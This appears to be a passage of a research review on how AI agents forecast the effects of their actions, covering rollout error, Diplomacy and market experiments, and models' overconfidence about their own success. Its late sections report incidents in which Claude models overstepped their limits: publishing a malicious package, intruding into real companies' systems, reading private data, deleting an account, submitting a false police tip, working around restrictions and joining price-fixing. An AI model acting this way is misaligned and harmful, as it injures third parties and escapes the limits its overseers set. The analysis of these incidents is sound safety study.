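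More sales records didn't help the models in the pricing study because the retailer had set prices in response to demand. Each of these AI records instead measures a deliberate change against a fixed starting point, so it gives direct evidence of that change's effect. Records from other settings can still mislead. A simple statistical method predicted that a change to the training procedure would help a small model called Nanochat, because similar changes had helped elsewhere. The change made Nanochat worse, as Claude had predicted without any records.

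### Forecasting and intervening in the same world

*CivWorldBench* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested both abilities in the strategy game Freeciv, in which computer-controlled civilisations trade, expand and fight. The researchers edited saved games, for example by changing the amount of money in a treasury, and ran them alongside unedited copies. Eleven language models had to predict how the two versions would differ. A perfect prediction scored 1, and predicting no effect scored 0.

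Ten of the eleven models predicted the direction of effects better than chance in the main test, but all eleven scored below zero on predicting their size, with Claude Opus 5 the highest at −0.08. One reason is that the models changed their forecasts about as much after placebo edits, designed to have almost no effect, as after real ones. GLM-5.3 was the best at forecasting ordinary quantities in the game but only eighth at predicting the direction of effects. GPT-5.6 Sol scored −0.60 on size by itself and +0.13 with tools and a manual on how the game works, so its low score was at least partly due to a lack of knowledge about this particular game.

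### How soon the outcomes came

Most of the outcomes in these studies followed soon after the intervention. People in a survey experiment usually answer within minutes of reading the text, and the AI research ideas needed only a training run or a test of the finished system. The Weibo questions covered at most 90 days after a rule change. Some of Vivalt's trials measured outcomes at several points, but the main results pool these measurements and so don't give a skill horizon for intervention effects.

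## Experiments in which models predict the results of an agent's next steps

Agents usually take many actions in a row, so an agent that plans ahead has to predict the result of its second action before it has seen the result of its first. In a rollout, each predicted state is the input to the next prediction, so one early mistake can make all the later predictions wrong. Researchers have measured this kind of prediction in computer terminals, where the agent is usually the only one acting, and in a board game and a betting market, where other people act too.

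### How mistakes compound

Suppose a world model predicts any single step correctly with probability p. If mistakes are independent, meaning that a mistake at one step doesn't change the chance of a mistake at any other, the chance of predicting all h steps correctly is pʰ.

| Accuracy per step | 5 steps | 10 steps | 50 steps | 100 steps |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 90% | 59% | 35% | 0.5% | 0.003% |
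| 95% | 77% | 60% | 8% | 0.6% |
| 99% | 95% | 90% | 61% | 37% |
| 99.9% | 99.5% | 99% | 95% | 90% |

Higher accuracy per step lets a model forecast much further ahead. A model that predicts each step with 90% accuracy has an even chance of getting about 7 steps in a row right, and at 99% this rises to about 69. In a chaotic system, by contrast, a tenfold gain in precision extends the forecast by only a fixed amount of time.

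Real mistakes are often not independent. *Agentic vs. Parametric World Models* (Song and Cai, 2026) gives the example of an agent that predicts a door has opened when it is still shut. If the agent doesn't check, it goes on planning as if it could walk through, and one false prediction leads to several more. For the same average accuracy, clustered mistakes leave more rollouts flawless than the formula implies. If a model makes 10 mistakes in 100 predictions and all of them fall in a single ten-step rollout, 90% of rollouts are flawless, compared with 35% in the table.

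When an agent observes the real state, its earlier mistakes no longer affect its next prediction, so its chance of getting the next step right returns to its single-step accuracy. If that accuracy is 95%, an agent that predicts a hundred steps in advance has a 0.6% chance of getting them all right. An agent that checks the real state every five steps has a 77% chance of getting each stretch of five right, however many steps it has already taken. But it sees the result of the fifth step only after taking it, which is too late to help it decide whether to start.

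Song and Cai also tested a way to catch mistakes before the agent acts. A small second model, trained on the actual results of actions, predicts the result of the agent's next step, and the agent reconsiders if this differs too much from its own prediction. Agents with this check completed 83.8% of their tasks, compared with 66.8% for agents that only replanned. The test simulated these agents with a program that imitated GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, so the gain may be different for current agents.

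### How large the error can become

Many predictions are off by some amount instead of simply right or wrong. Suppose each new prediction adds an error of at most ε, and the environment multiplies any existing error by at most L per step. The error after k steps is then at most

$$\epsilon\,(1 + L + L^2 + \dots + L^{k-1})$$

as *Chunk-wise Model-based Policy Optimization* (2026) proves in a few lines. After ten steps, the limit is just under 2ε if L is 0.5, 10ε if L is 1, and 1,023ε if L is 2. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) traces this kind of result to work by Asadi and colleagues in 2018. The true error may be much smaller, because, as *Beyond a single latent space* (2026) points out about a similar bound, the calculation assumes that errors never cancel out.

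For an agent that learns from rewards, it matters more how far prediction errors can distort the reward it expects. Janner, Fu and colleagues (2019), in *When to Trust Your Model*, derived a limit on this. Let η be the total reward that a policy, meaning a rule for choosing actions, really earns, and let η̂ be the total it earns inside the world model. Then

$$\eta \ge \hat{\eta} - \left[\frac{2\gamma r_{max}(\epsilon_m + 2\epsilon_\pi)}{(1-\gamma)^2} + \frac{4 r_{max}\epsilon_\pi}{1-\gamma}\right]$$

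Here r_max is the largest reward per step, and ε_m is the model's error on a single step, measured as a difference between probabilities. ε_π measures how much the policy differs from the one that produced the model's training data. The discount factor γ is slightly below 1 and gives later rewards less weight, so the agent effectively looks 1/(1 − γ) steps ahead. The policy's actual reward is at least what the model predicts minus a penalty that grows with the square of that number of steps.

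Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1, the policy is the one that produced the data, and the model's one-step error is 1%. With γ at 0.9, the agent looks about 10 steps ahead, its total reward is at most 10, and the penalty is 1.8. With γ at 0.99, it looks about 100 steps ahead and its total reward is at most 100, but the penalty is 198. Because the penalty exceeds the maximum total reward, the guarantee doesn't rule out a total of zero.

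Janner and colleagues addressed this by starting each rollout from a state the agent had visited and stopping after k steps. The part of the penalty that comes from the model's error then grows only in proportion to k. In the example with γ at 0.99, five-step rollouts reduce the penalty from 198 to 10. This second bound is tightest at k = 0, which would mean not using the model at all. They considered that too pessimistic, so they measured how quickly a model's error grows as the policy moves away from the model's training data. They found that the error grows more slowly when the model has more data.

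When the bound uses the model's error under the new policy, ε_m′, extending a rollout from k steps to k + 1 improves the guarantee as long as γᵏε_π is greater than ε_m′. Records of the old policy's actions are a poor guide to a new policy that acts very differently, so a flawed model can be a better guide over a limited number of steps. In the paper's experiments, many short rollouts let agents learn much faster than earlier methods did, including on long tasks where other agents that learned from world models failed entirely.

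In *Understanding Rollout Error in Graph World Models*, Song and Cai (2026) add that the growth of errors depends on how the parts of an environment are connected. They treat the environment as a network, whose nodes might be programs and whose links show which program depends on which. Their L is the product of one factor for the learned model and one for the network. For 50 nodes, the network factor is 2 if the nodes form a chain and 49 if every node is linked to every other.

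If the links can change, the model has to predict them too, and each of the two kinds of error increases the other. Suppose each kind would shrink by 10% per step on its own, but a fifth of each is also added to the other. If both errors start at 1, both are 0.9 + 0.2 = 1.1 after one step, and they keep growing by 10% per step.

The experiments on fixed networks only weakly support the network factor as a predictor of error. The fully linked network had by far the largest factor, yet it had the smallest error after 32 steps, and none of its three runs went out of control. All three runs went out of control on a network that had a few heavily linked nodes and a factor of just under 6. These results are consistent with the bound, which only limits how large the error can be, but they suggest that the factor is a poor guide in practice to which environments are hard to predict.

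### When the agent is the only one acting

The consequences of an action are relatively easy to predict in a computer terminal, where users type commands, because usually little changes until the agent types something and the response mostly follows fixed rules. In *Qwen-AgentWorld*, Zuo, Xiao and colleagues (2026) trained Alibaba's Qwen language models to predict what an agent will see next in seven settings, including terminals, programming, web search and Android phones. Their data came from more than 10 million sequences of actions and responses.

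In one experiment, an ordinary Qwen model received part of this training and then carried out tasks from Terminal-Bench 2.0, which an agent completes by typing commands. In its written reasoning, the model sometimes stated what it expected a command to do. These predictions were correct 69.9% of the time before the training and 78.3% afterwards. If mistakes were independent, the chance of five correct predictions in a row would rise from 17% to 29%.

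One task was to set up a mailing list on a mail server that kept rejecting the list's address as unknown. Before the training, the model predicted that changing how the server routes mail would fix the problem, and it tried one routing setting after another until time ran out. After the training, it predicted that the server would reject an unknown address before looking up the route. It added the address to the server's list of recipients, and the mailing list worked.

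The 78.3% figure covers only steps where the model wrote down a prediction, and the model may have done so more often when the result was easy to predict. The two versions of the model also worked through the tasks separately, so they didn't predict the same steps. The share of tasks completed rose from 33% to 40%, but the training may have helped in ways other than improving prediction.

Zuo and colleagues also built a benchmark of 2,170 steps taken from real work by five AI agents. GPT-5.2 compares each predicted response with the real one and marks it on criteria such as format, factual accuracy and consistency, and the average becomes a score out of 100. The marking is lenient about details that no one could predict. The contents of a file have to match exactly if the agent wrote the file itself, but any plausible version number is accepted for software that was already installed.

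The larger Qwen-AgentWorld model had the best overall score, 58.7, just ahead of GPT-5.4 at 58.3. The best score in programming was 68.5, but the best in web search was only 37.8. Search results depend on facts that the agent can't work out from its earlier steps, and on web pages that other people keep changing. Every prediction in the benchmark starts from the real history, so these scores don't show how errors would compound if a model built on its own predictions.

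Hidden information was a problem in another test too. Zuo and colleagues used Qwen-AgentWorld to imitate software tools while a second agent practised on them. After this practice, the agent's success rate on a benchmark of real tools fell slightly, from 32.4% to 31.5%. The researchers then described the hidden state to the simulator, such as what the databases contained and who had permission to do what, and told it how to respond. After the agent practised with this simulator, its success rate was 36.1%. Some of the gain may come from the instructions on how to respond, which included deliberate faults for the agent to overcome. Still, an agent predicting the effect of switching off a server is in much the same position as the first simulator if nobody has told the agent what the server does.

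### When others act too

Most consequences outside a terminal also depend on what other people do. Ni, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *From Single-Actor Environments to Multi-Actor Event Worlds*, separate the two parts of such a forecast:

$$P(\text{outcome} \mid \text{own action}) = \sum_{\text{others' actions}} P(\text{others' actions}) \times P(\text{outcome} \mid \text{all actions})$$

where every probability also takes the history so far into account. The first factor is a forecast of what the others will do, and the second is a forecast of how the world responds once everyone has acted.

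The researchers applied this to Diplomacy, a board game in which seven players move armies and fleets around a map of Europe. All players write their orders in secret, and the orders take effect at the same time. Suppose England orders an army into Belgium, and there is a 40% chance that France sends an equally strong army there, in which case neither gets in. If nobody else interferes, England's chance of success is 0.4 × 0 + 0.6 × 1, or 60%. The 0 and the 1 come from the rules of the game, so the only uncertainty is about what France will do.

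To measure the two parts separately, Ni and colleagues had language models predict the next board from records of games in which the human players could not exchange messages. In one version, a model received every player's orders and only had to apply the rules. In the other, it received one player's orders and had to anticipate the rest. The researchers trained two small open models, Qwen3-1.7B and Qwen3-8B, on 20,000 examples from the game records and another 20,000 from the market. They also tested OpenAI's GPT-6-Luna and GPT-6-Sol without this training.

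Qwen3-8B predicted the whole next board exactly in 65.1% of cases when given every player's orders, and in 20.8% when given only one player's. In the phases where players move and fight, its accuracy fell from 30.8% to 1.8%. No model did better in those phases than a simple rule that carries out the player's own orders and assumes everyone else stays put. GPT-6-Sol's accuracy over all phases fell from 40.5% to 7.5%. It worked without the map and at low reasoning effort, so the strongest current models might do better.

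Exact match is a strict standard because errors compound across players as well as across steps. A forecaster who predicts each of twenty orders correctly with 90% probability gets all twenty right only 12% of the time. When scored unit by unit, on a scale where 100 is perfect, Qwen3-8B fell only from 97.7 to 84.3 without the other players' orders. But a forecast that nothing on the board will change scores 81.5, so the model did only slightly better than that without those orders.

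The second test used the prediction market Polymarket. The models predicted whether a price would fall, stay the same or rise over the next hour. Qwen3-8B was right in 65.5% of cases when given all traders' orders and 60.2% when given only one trader's. The gap is smaller than in Diplomacy partly because a large order can move the price by itself, which makes the other traders' orders less important to the prediction. For Qwen3-1.7B, including the other traders' orders added about 22 percentage points when the one trader did nothing, but only about one point when that trader placed a large order.

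### Five steps ahead

Ni and colleagues also had the models predict five consecutive phases of Diplomacy. In one version, the model based each prediction on its own previous one, and in the other it received the real board before every step. The table gives the unit-by-unit score at the fifth step.

| Model | Other players' orders | From its own predictions | From the real board |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
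| Qwen3-8B | Given | 94.1 | 97.9 |
| Qwen3-8B | Hidden | 55.4 | 86.5 |
| GPT-6-Sol | Given | 83.4 | 96.4 |
| GPT-6-Sol | Hidden | 53.9 | 86.6 |

Seeing the real board at each step raises Qwen3-8B's score by about 31 points when the orders are hidden, but by only about 4 when they are given.

These results also allow a rough check of the pʰ formula. With all orders given, Qwen3-8B predicted the fifth board exactly in 68.8% of cases when it started from the real fourth board. If every step were that accurate and mistakes were independent, 15% of its five-step rollouts would be entirely correct. 13.2% of them ended on the right board. For GPT-6-Sol, the formula gives 6%, but only 0.2% of rollouts ended on the right board. The formula may overestimate accuracy partly because every rollout began with a movement phase, the hardest kind to predict.

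On Polymarket, the trained models predicted a day's price movement better with a single prediction than by chaining 24 hourly ones, even though the chained version received fresh data on trading activity every hour. When it had all the orders, Qwen3-8B predicted the direction correctly in 63.8% of cases with a single prediction and 61.2% by chaining. Errors have fewer chances to compound in a single long prediction, but it doesn't show the intermediate steps.

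### What more data and larger models improved

The next table gives the share of Diplomacy boards that the Qwen models predicted exactly after different amounts of training. The number in each model's name is its size in billions of parameters, the values that training adjusts.

| Model | Training examples | All orders given | Other players' orders hidden |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 5,000 | 48.9% | 16.2% |
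| Qwen3-1.7B | 320,000 | 88.4% | 25.4% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 20,000 | 57.6% | 20.5% |
| Qwen3-8B | 20,000 | 65.1% | 20.8% |
| Qwen3-8B | 320,000 | 93.8% | 24.4% |

With enough data, the models nearly mastered the rules, but they improved much less at predicting what the other players would do. When orders were hidden, most of the gains came from the phases in which players only retreat, build or remove units, and accuracy in the movement phases never rose above 2%.

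Other kinds of help made little difference. Showing Qwen3-1.7B up to ten earlier phases of the game raised its accuracy with hidden orders by at most about two points. In a separate set of games where players could negotiate, reading the player's messages did not raise accuracy. Asking Qwen3-8B to predict the other players' orders before predicting the board raised its accuracy from 20.8% to 22.9%.

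Some of the remaining error is probably unavoidable, since players write their orders in secret and have good reason to be unpredictable. Ni and colleagues also tested DipNet, a program that had learned from far more human games. It predicted 45.9% of the other players' individual orders, compared with 30.7% for Qwen3-8B. Even combined with perfect knowledge of the rules, its predictions got only 24.7% of boards exactly right. The researchers did not test experienced human players, so nobody knows how close the models are to the best achievable accuracy.

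### Effects that were not there

Ni and colleagues also tested how well the models predict the effect of changing a player's orders. They had the models predict the board under the original orders and under a replacement set. The game's rules program, which can work out the result of any orders, provided the correct board for each.

When a change made no difference to the next board, Qwen3-8B still predicted a difference 59.6% of the time without the other players' orders and 29.4% of the time with them. Ni and colleagues explain that a model may fill in different orders for the other players in each prediction. But the other players write their orders in secret at the same time, so they can't react to the change. A model could avoid part of this error by filling in the others' orders once and using them for both predictions.

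That wouldn't fix the problem in all the models. GPT-6-Sol predicted a nonexistent difference in 40.4% of these cases without the other players' orders and in 83.3% with them. Some of these errors came from inconsistency. When the researchers repeated identical requests, GPT-6-Sol gave the same answer every time in only 3 of 17 groups. The models in *CivWorldBench* showed a similar weakness with placebo edits.

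### Plans that worked only inside the model

Ni and colleagues then tested whether plans made inside a world model would succeed in the real game. DipNet chose one player's orders over ten phases. A plan counted as a success if that player finished with at least as many supply centres (the cities that players fight over) as it had at the start.

When Qwen3-8B predicted each new board without seeing the other players' orders, 82.8% of the plans succeeded in its predictions. Only 42.2% succeeded when the same orders were replayed in the real game against six opponents, also played by DipNet. When DipNet chose its orders in the real game from the start, its success rate was 65.0%.

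The drop from 82.8% to 42.2% measures how much the model overestimated its plans, presumably because the opponents it predicted put up too little resistance. The gap between 42.2% and 65.0% arises partly because a player in the real game sees the new board after every phase and can adjust to the unexpected, which a replayed plan can't do. When the model was given the opponents' orders, 55.6% of plans succeeded inside it and 50.6% in the real game, so most of the overestimate disappeared.

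A world model that forecasts poorly can still generate useful training data. The researchers trained new players on examples from successful games, some real and some simulated by a world model. A player trained on 1,000 real games succeeded in 47.5% of its real games. With 1,000 simulated games added to the training data, the success rate was 53.5%, almost as high as the 54.0% for a player trained on 2,000 real games.

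### Why the best-looking plan disappoints

An agent that compares many plans and picks the one with the highest predicted value will tend to overestimate that plan's value, even if its predictions are right on average. A plan can rank first because it is good or because the model overestimated it, and the largest overestimate is likely to grow as the agent compares more plans.

Suppose the plans' true gains and the model's prediction errors are all independent and follow bell curves centered on zero, with a standard deviation of 1 for the gains and 3 for the errors. The predictions then have a variance of 1 + 9 = 10, and only a tenth of that comes from real differences between plans. On average, the chosen plan's true gain is therefore a tenth of its predicted gain.

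| Plans compared | Average predicted gain of the chosen plan | Average real gain |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 4.9 | 0.5 |
| 100 | 7.9 | 0.8 |
| 1,000 | 10.3 | 1.0 |

Searching through more plans helps a little here, but the gap between predicted and actual gains grows much faster than the actual gains. An agent with a record of past predictions and results could divide every predicted gain by ten. Its predictions would then be realistic, but it would still choose the same plan.

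In Ni and colleagues' Diplomacy experiments, an agent chose among several sets of orders at each movement phase by predicting the board that would result from each. When the world model was given the opponents' real orders, the agent did better with more options. With ten options, the best-trained world model, a Qwen3-1.7B, did nearly as well as the game's own rules program. Without the opponents' orders, the agent gained almost nothing from having more than one option. As the researchers raised the number of options to 32, the predicted gain from the chosen orders kept growing, but the real gain did not.

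Choosing plans by their predicted outcomes can also hide danger. *Towards Safe World Models* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a robot whose world model loses track of an obstacle that is out of sight. The model predicts a clear path, so the planner picks it. An agent that looks for the plan with the least predicted harm will favour plans whose harm the model has missed, which is a problem for safety checks that rely on the same model.

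A common defence against model errors is to train several models and treat disagreement between them as a warning. This counts against plans whose results are especially uncertain, so it can change which plan the agent picks, unlike dividing every prediction by the same number. In tests by Janner and colleagues, combining several models with short rollouts was enough to stop agents from exploiting the models' errors. Comparing models can't reveal an error they all share, such as a dependency missing from all their training data.

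### From games and one-hour markets to the world

In some ways, Diplomacy is easier to predict than the world. Its rules never change, every player can see the whole board, and the opponents in the planning tests were copies of one program that did not learn from the agent's behaviour. The high scores when all orders were given therefore depend on a simplicity that companies and governments lack. The game is also unusually hard to predict in other ways, because it rewards players for surprising each other. Colleagues who share a calendar try to be predictable, so an agent working with them may find their actions much easier to forecast.

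Ni and colleagues used data from Polymarket, a real market, so they could not test what would have happened if a trader had acted differently. Their main test reaches only one hour ahead. Over that hour, Qwen3-8B forecast the size of price changes somewhat better than a rule that prices stay the same. Its skill score was about 0.14 with one trader's orders and 0.22 with everyone's, based on a measure related to the Brier score but designed for quantities. Over 24 hours, no model beat the same rule on average error, even with every trader's orders. The two results use different measures, but they suggest that the models' skill horizon for the size of price changes is less than a day. The models kept some skill at predicting the direction. Qwen3-8B was right 59.0% of the time with only one trader's orders, while always predicting a fall would have been right 49.4% of the time.

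The number of steps in these experiments doesn't translate into days. A terminal command may take a second, while a round of moves in Diplomacy represents half a year. The number of other people's decisions between an action and its outcome is probably a better guide to how hard the outcome is to predict. When an agent switches off a server, the errors in the next minute depend almost entirely on the agent and the machines. If the server's disk held a company's tax program, whether the company's tax return is late a year later also depends on whether an accountant kept a copy of the program, whether the company has changed its software by then, and whether anyone noticed in time that the disk was missing.

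## Models' estimates of their own success, and what deployed agents failed to foresee

The long-run consequences of an action depend partly on what the agent does next, as when the server agent later deleted the disk that held the tax program. Suppose the company has a 60% chance of losing the program for good if the agent wipes the disk, and a 1% chance if the agent keeps the disk. An agent that gives itself only a 5% chance of wiping the disk will forecast a 4% risk of loss. If it would actually wipe the disk half the time, the true risk is about 30%. The agent could make this mistake even if it knew everything about the company's systems, because the error is in predicting its own behaviour.

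An agent's chance of finishing the job also matters, because an agent that starts moving a database and fails halfway can leave the company worse off than if it had never begun.

### Estimating success before starting

*Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (Barkan, Black and Sourbut, 2025) asked models for the probability that they would solve each of 1,140 short programming tasks, then had them try. Every model overestimated its success rate, though most gave somewhat higher probabilities to the tasks they went on to solve. Newer and larger models were generally no better at distinguishing the tasks they would solve from those they would fail. In the Claude family, however, the more capable models were less overconfident and seemed better at making this distinction.

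In a second experiment, the models could accept or decline nine contracts in a row, earning $1 for each success and losing $1 for each failure. The researchers chose the tasks so that a model could solve half of them, so accepting every contract earned nothing on average. A model that knew exactly which tasks it could solve would have averaged 50 cents per contract. GPT-4.1 barely changed its behaviour after failures and roughly broke even. By the fifth contract, Claude Sonnet 3.5 was accepting only about half the time, and its profits rose. It now turned down the tasks it was less sure of, though it had become no better at telling which ones it could solve. All the models chose fairly rationally given the probabilities they stated, so their poor results came mainly from errors in those estimates.

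Overconfidence was still common in October 2026. *Blind Spots* (2026) asked models to estimate their chance of success on tasks in a computer terminal after reading only the task description. The least overconfident model, GLM-5.2, overestimated its success rate by 13 percentage points on one set of tasks and 15 on a harder set. The small model Qwen3.5-9B overestimated its rate by 38 and 41 points. All the models lowered their estimates for the harder tasks, but by less than their success rates fell, so part of the overconfidence in such studies may come from testing models on hard tasks. For example, a model that always answered 70% would look overconfident on a hard benchmark and underconfident on an easy one.

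### Estimating success along the way

*Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026) tested whether estimates of an agent's success improve as the agent works and learns more about the task. It used 100 programming tasks that each required changes to several files. At several points, a separate copy of the model that did the work estimated the chance of success. The table gives the average estimates.

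| Model | A quarter through | Halfway | Three-quarters through | After reviewing the result | Actual success rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 67% | 63% | 47% | 73% | 35% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 87% | 80% | 67% | 77% | 22% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 58% | 37% | 17% | 61% | 27% |

Errors this large make a forecast less accurate than predicting the base rate every time. Someone who gave every task a 73% chance of success when 35% succeed would have a Brier score of 0.37 (lower is better), compared with 0.23 for giving every task a 35% chance.

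The estimates fell during the work by about as much on tasks that succeeded as on tasks that failed, so the drop may not reflect learning. Claude's estimates fell slightly more on the tasks it went on to complete (46 points) than on the others (38). Estimates made before any work began separated successes from failures a little better than reviews of the finished work did, though the differences are within the margin of error. Kaddour and colleagues suggest that a plausible-looking solution reassures the reviewer and distracts from how hard the task is.

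Asking the reviewer to look for bugs reduced the share of failed tasks to which it gave at least a 70% chance of success, from 72% to 45%. For GPT-5.2-Codex, however, estimates fell almost equally for successful and failed work, so a simple statistical correction would have worked better. For the other two models, estimates fell more for failed work, but with only 100 tasks this could be chance.

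Barkan and colleagues asked the working model itself to estimate its chance of success after every action it took on 499 programming tasks. All the Claude Sonnet models grew more overconfident as they went on. Only GPT-4o, the weakest model tested, became much less overconfident. The two studies differ on whether confidence rises or falls during a task, perhaps because a model judges its own unfinished work differently from a copy's. In both studies, estimates made later in a task were often no more informative than earlier ones.

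Some of this uncertainty can't be removed at the start. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) had two small Qwen2.5 agents attempt the same simulated household tasks repeatedly. At the first step, their confidence did not predict which attempts at a task would succeed, unsurprisingly, since the attempts had not yet diverged. Over all steps, the agents' predictions had an AUC of 0.65, where 0.5 is chance. But a rule based only on the number of steps taken scored 0.75 for one agent and 0.68 for the other, presumably because failed attempts tend to take more steps.

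### Predicting their own choices

An agent may know that it will probably succeed without knowing how. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) summarises two studies of whether models can predict their own behaviour. Laine and colleagues found that several models, including GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, were fairly good at predicting their own answers to hypothetical questions. But when two decision rules fitted a scenario equally well, the models were only slightly better than chance at predicting which one they would follow. Binder and colleagues found that models trained to predict their own behaviour did better than other models trained to predict the same behaviour. A model may therefore have some information about itself that an outside observer lacks, although the survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) calls the evidence mixed.

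More recent work is less encouraging. *Strangers to Themselves* (2026), which asked models how likely they were to take particular actions in different situations, concludes that what models say about themselves is generic. According to *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models* (2026), models overwhelmingly fail to estimate what they would have decided if the situation had been different. It proposes letting the model put the altered question to a copy of itself and read the answer. This is practical for a single decision. But to predict its hundredth action this way, an agent would first have to simulate the previous ninety-nine and the world's response to each, and errors would compound as they do in any long rollout.

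### Four intrusions into real systems

In September 2026, Anthropic, which develops Claude, published an assessment of four incidents in which its models had entered real outside systems during security exercises. Each model had to find a hidden piece of data in a fictional company's network. It was told it had no internet access, but a configuration error had left it connected. The runs lasted 10 to 34 hours.

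An agent might do this because it doesn't foresee the effect of its actions, because it foresees the effect but believes its surroundings are simulated, or because it foresees a harm but gives it too little weight. To find out what drove the models, Anthropic restarted them from points in the original runs, sometimes after editing the evidence they were shown.

In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package on PyPI, the public repository for Python packages. Fifteen outside systems installed it, and the model went on to enter a security company's live database. A lack of foresight doesn't explain this, because more than a thousand actions before it published the package, the model wrote that uploading it to the real PyPI would be a real attack and not acceptable. It then decided that the internet it could see was probably simulated.

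In July, Anthropic accepted that belief as the explanation, but it now thinks it relied too much on what the model said it believed. When Anthropic showed separate copies of Mythos 5 the same evidence piece by piece, the copies judged 79% of it to come from real systems. During the incident, the model clearly made that judgement at only about 1% of its actions, so it judged the evidence less well than it was able to.

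The model's misjudgment of its surroundings can't be the whole explanation either. In reruns from just before it committed to its plan, it acknowledged that the target might be real about 11% of the time, and 88% of the time when signs of a real target were added. Yet it went ahead in about 45% of reruns with or without those signs. It avoided the original route in every rerun only when it was explicitly told that the target was on the public internet, and in 22% of those reruns it looked for a simulated way to upload the package instead. When an investigator asked for the probability that the target was real, the model answered 5%. Asked why it was continuing, it lowered the figure to between 1% and 2%. Even a 5% chance of attacking a real company is a strong reason to abandon an exercise, so the model gave the possible harm far too little weight.

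The second case, which involved an unreleased research model, better fits the explanation that the model misjudged what was real. The model spent a long time testing whether the internet was real and concluded that it was in a sealed replica. Much later, it recognised the name of a real company and stopped. When Anthropic reran the episode with a statement added to the model's reasoning that its surroundings were real, the model stopped every time. Without that statement, it stopped within ten actions in only 5.5% of reruns from the same point, so the original outcome was partly luck.

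Anthropic also asked this model 300 times whether it would continue if it knew for certain that the target was real, and 225 times it answered that it would not. In 210 of those 225 cases it then carried on with the task, usually after arguing that the target was simulated or narrowing what it planned to do. Its forecast of its own behavior may have been correct, since certainty did stop the model, but the forecast was of little use because the model so rarely became certain.

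Claude Opus 4.7 knew that its target was a real company. It attacked because the company had nearly the same name as the fictional one, and it assumed that the company had agreed to take part. In reruns, more evidence that the company was real made no difference. A notice forbidding access reduced the share of reruns in which the model touched the company's systems from 69% to 23%, and a firmer note from the operator reduced it to zero. The model's main error was assuming it had permission, which it almost never checked. When Anthropic asked who had given permission, it always conceded that its actions were not permitted. It had also probably deleted a real user's account, and its later admission doesn't show whether it foresaw this.

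The clearest failure of foresight came from an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. It gave its target the same network address as another machine, which made the target unreachable and the exercise impossible. It tried to end the exercise, but the command didn't work, and neither did seven later attempts. It then entered an outside party's machine, which it took to be part of the exercise, and read one person's private information. An agent with better foresight could have predicted that changing the address would cut off the target. To predict the intrusion as well, it would have had to know that the command was faulty and what it would choose to do hundreds of actions later.

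Anthropic also found that Mythos 5 stopped in 90% of reruns when a reminder to stay within the exercise was the last thing it had read, but in only 40% when it had taken three more turns since the reminder. An agent's immediate response to an instruction is therefore a poor guide to what it will do even a few steps later.

The edited records in these experiments may have caused behaviour that would not occur in a real run, and Anthropic relied heavily on AI models to classify the results. METR, an independent evaluator, has agreed to investigate the incidents separately.

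In a simulated version of the Mythos 5 incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in about 80% of runs, compared with about 30% for the newer Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. The newer models took such actions only after stating that their surroundings were simulated. They were right, so the test doesn't show how they would behave if they mistook a real environment for a simulated one.

### Forms on real websites

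Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026) describes less severe incidents. Claude models submitted sensitive forms on real websites and worked around restrictions to reach data, in some cases on sites run by US government agencies. Anthropic judged the real-world impact minimal.

In one test, Claude Haiku 4.5 had to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. On 18 July, it reached a Philadelphia police page about an unsolved murder and filled in the form for tips. It wrote that it recalled seeing someone near the scene who matched the description, although the page contained no description. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) reports that the instructions prohibited logging in, making purchases and submitting anything destructive, but did not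 prohibit submitting forms.

Each of the three explanations could fit. The model may have treated the form as a set of boxes to fill in and never considered that a detective might read it. It may have considered this but thought the page was a test. Or it may have understood that the page was real but prioritized completing its example task. The message ends with a request to be contacted, but a model can produce that phrase by imitating other tips, without expecting a reply. Reruns with edited evidence, like those for the September incidents, could help decide between the explanations.

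The evidence is a little clearer for most of the other cases. Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that Anthropic describes most of the behaviour as "persistence", meaning that Claude works around a restriction when it can't complete a task as given. A model that works around a restriction has usually encountered it, so ignorance of the restriction is an unlikely explanation. The model may still have failed to foresee any harm that would follow.

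The false tip did little damage because the website marked it as spam and never forwarded it to the police. The police learned of it from Anthropic on 7 October, nearly twelve weeks after the model sent it. If a detective had acted on the tip, nobody could have corrected the error during those weeks.

### Foresight over weeks

When a model runs a business for weeks in a trial, any profit may come more from quick corrections, such as ordering less stock after a slow week, than from good forecasts. To measure longer-range foresight, researchers would have to ask the model for regular forecasts, such as next month's sales with and without a price rise, and score them.

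In one business evaluation that Anthropic mentions, Claude Fable 5 found reasons to take part in price-fixing, although it had previously described the practice as unethical. A forecast based on that earlier statement would have been wrong. Because the model had already identified price-fixing as unethical, its conduct looks more like a failure to give that objection enough weight than a failure of foresight.

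### What incident reports leave out

When an agent foresees harm and does something else, there is no incident to report. Suppose one agent has 1,000 chances to cause harm and avoids 990 of them, while another has 20 and avoids 10. Both will have ten incidents on record, although the first avoided harm 99% of the time and the second only half the time.

Anthropic searched about 481 million records of its models' work and found no other cases as severe as the four it had identified. This is some reassurance that such intrusions are rare, though most of those records probably offered no opportunity for one. A smaller set of tests comes closer to giving a usable rate. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions affecting real people or organisations in 9 of 43 runs by the UK AI Security Institute, a government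 body that had deliberately given it internet access. The count doesn't show whether the model foresaw harm and avoided it in the other 34 runs or had no opportunity to cause any.

Incident reports are also more likely to cover harm that appears quickly and can be traced to the agent. An investigator can find a malicious package or a false tip in the records, but a company that finds its tax program missing months after an agent wiped the disk may never connect the loss to the agent.

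## Penalties on an agent's impact and the foresight they require

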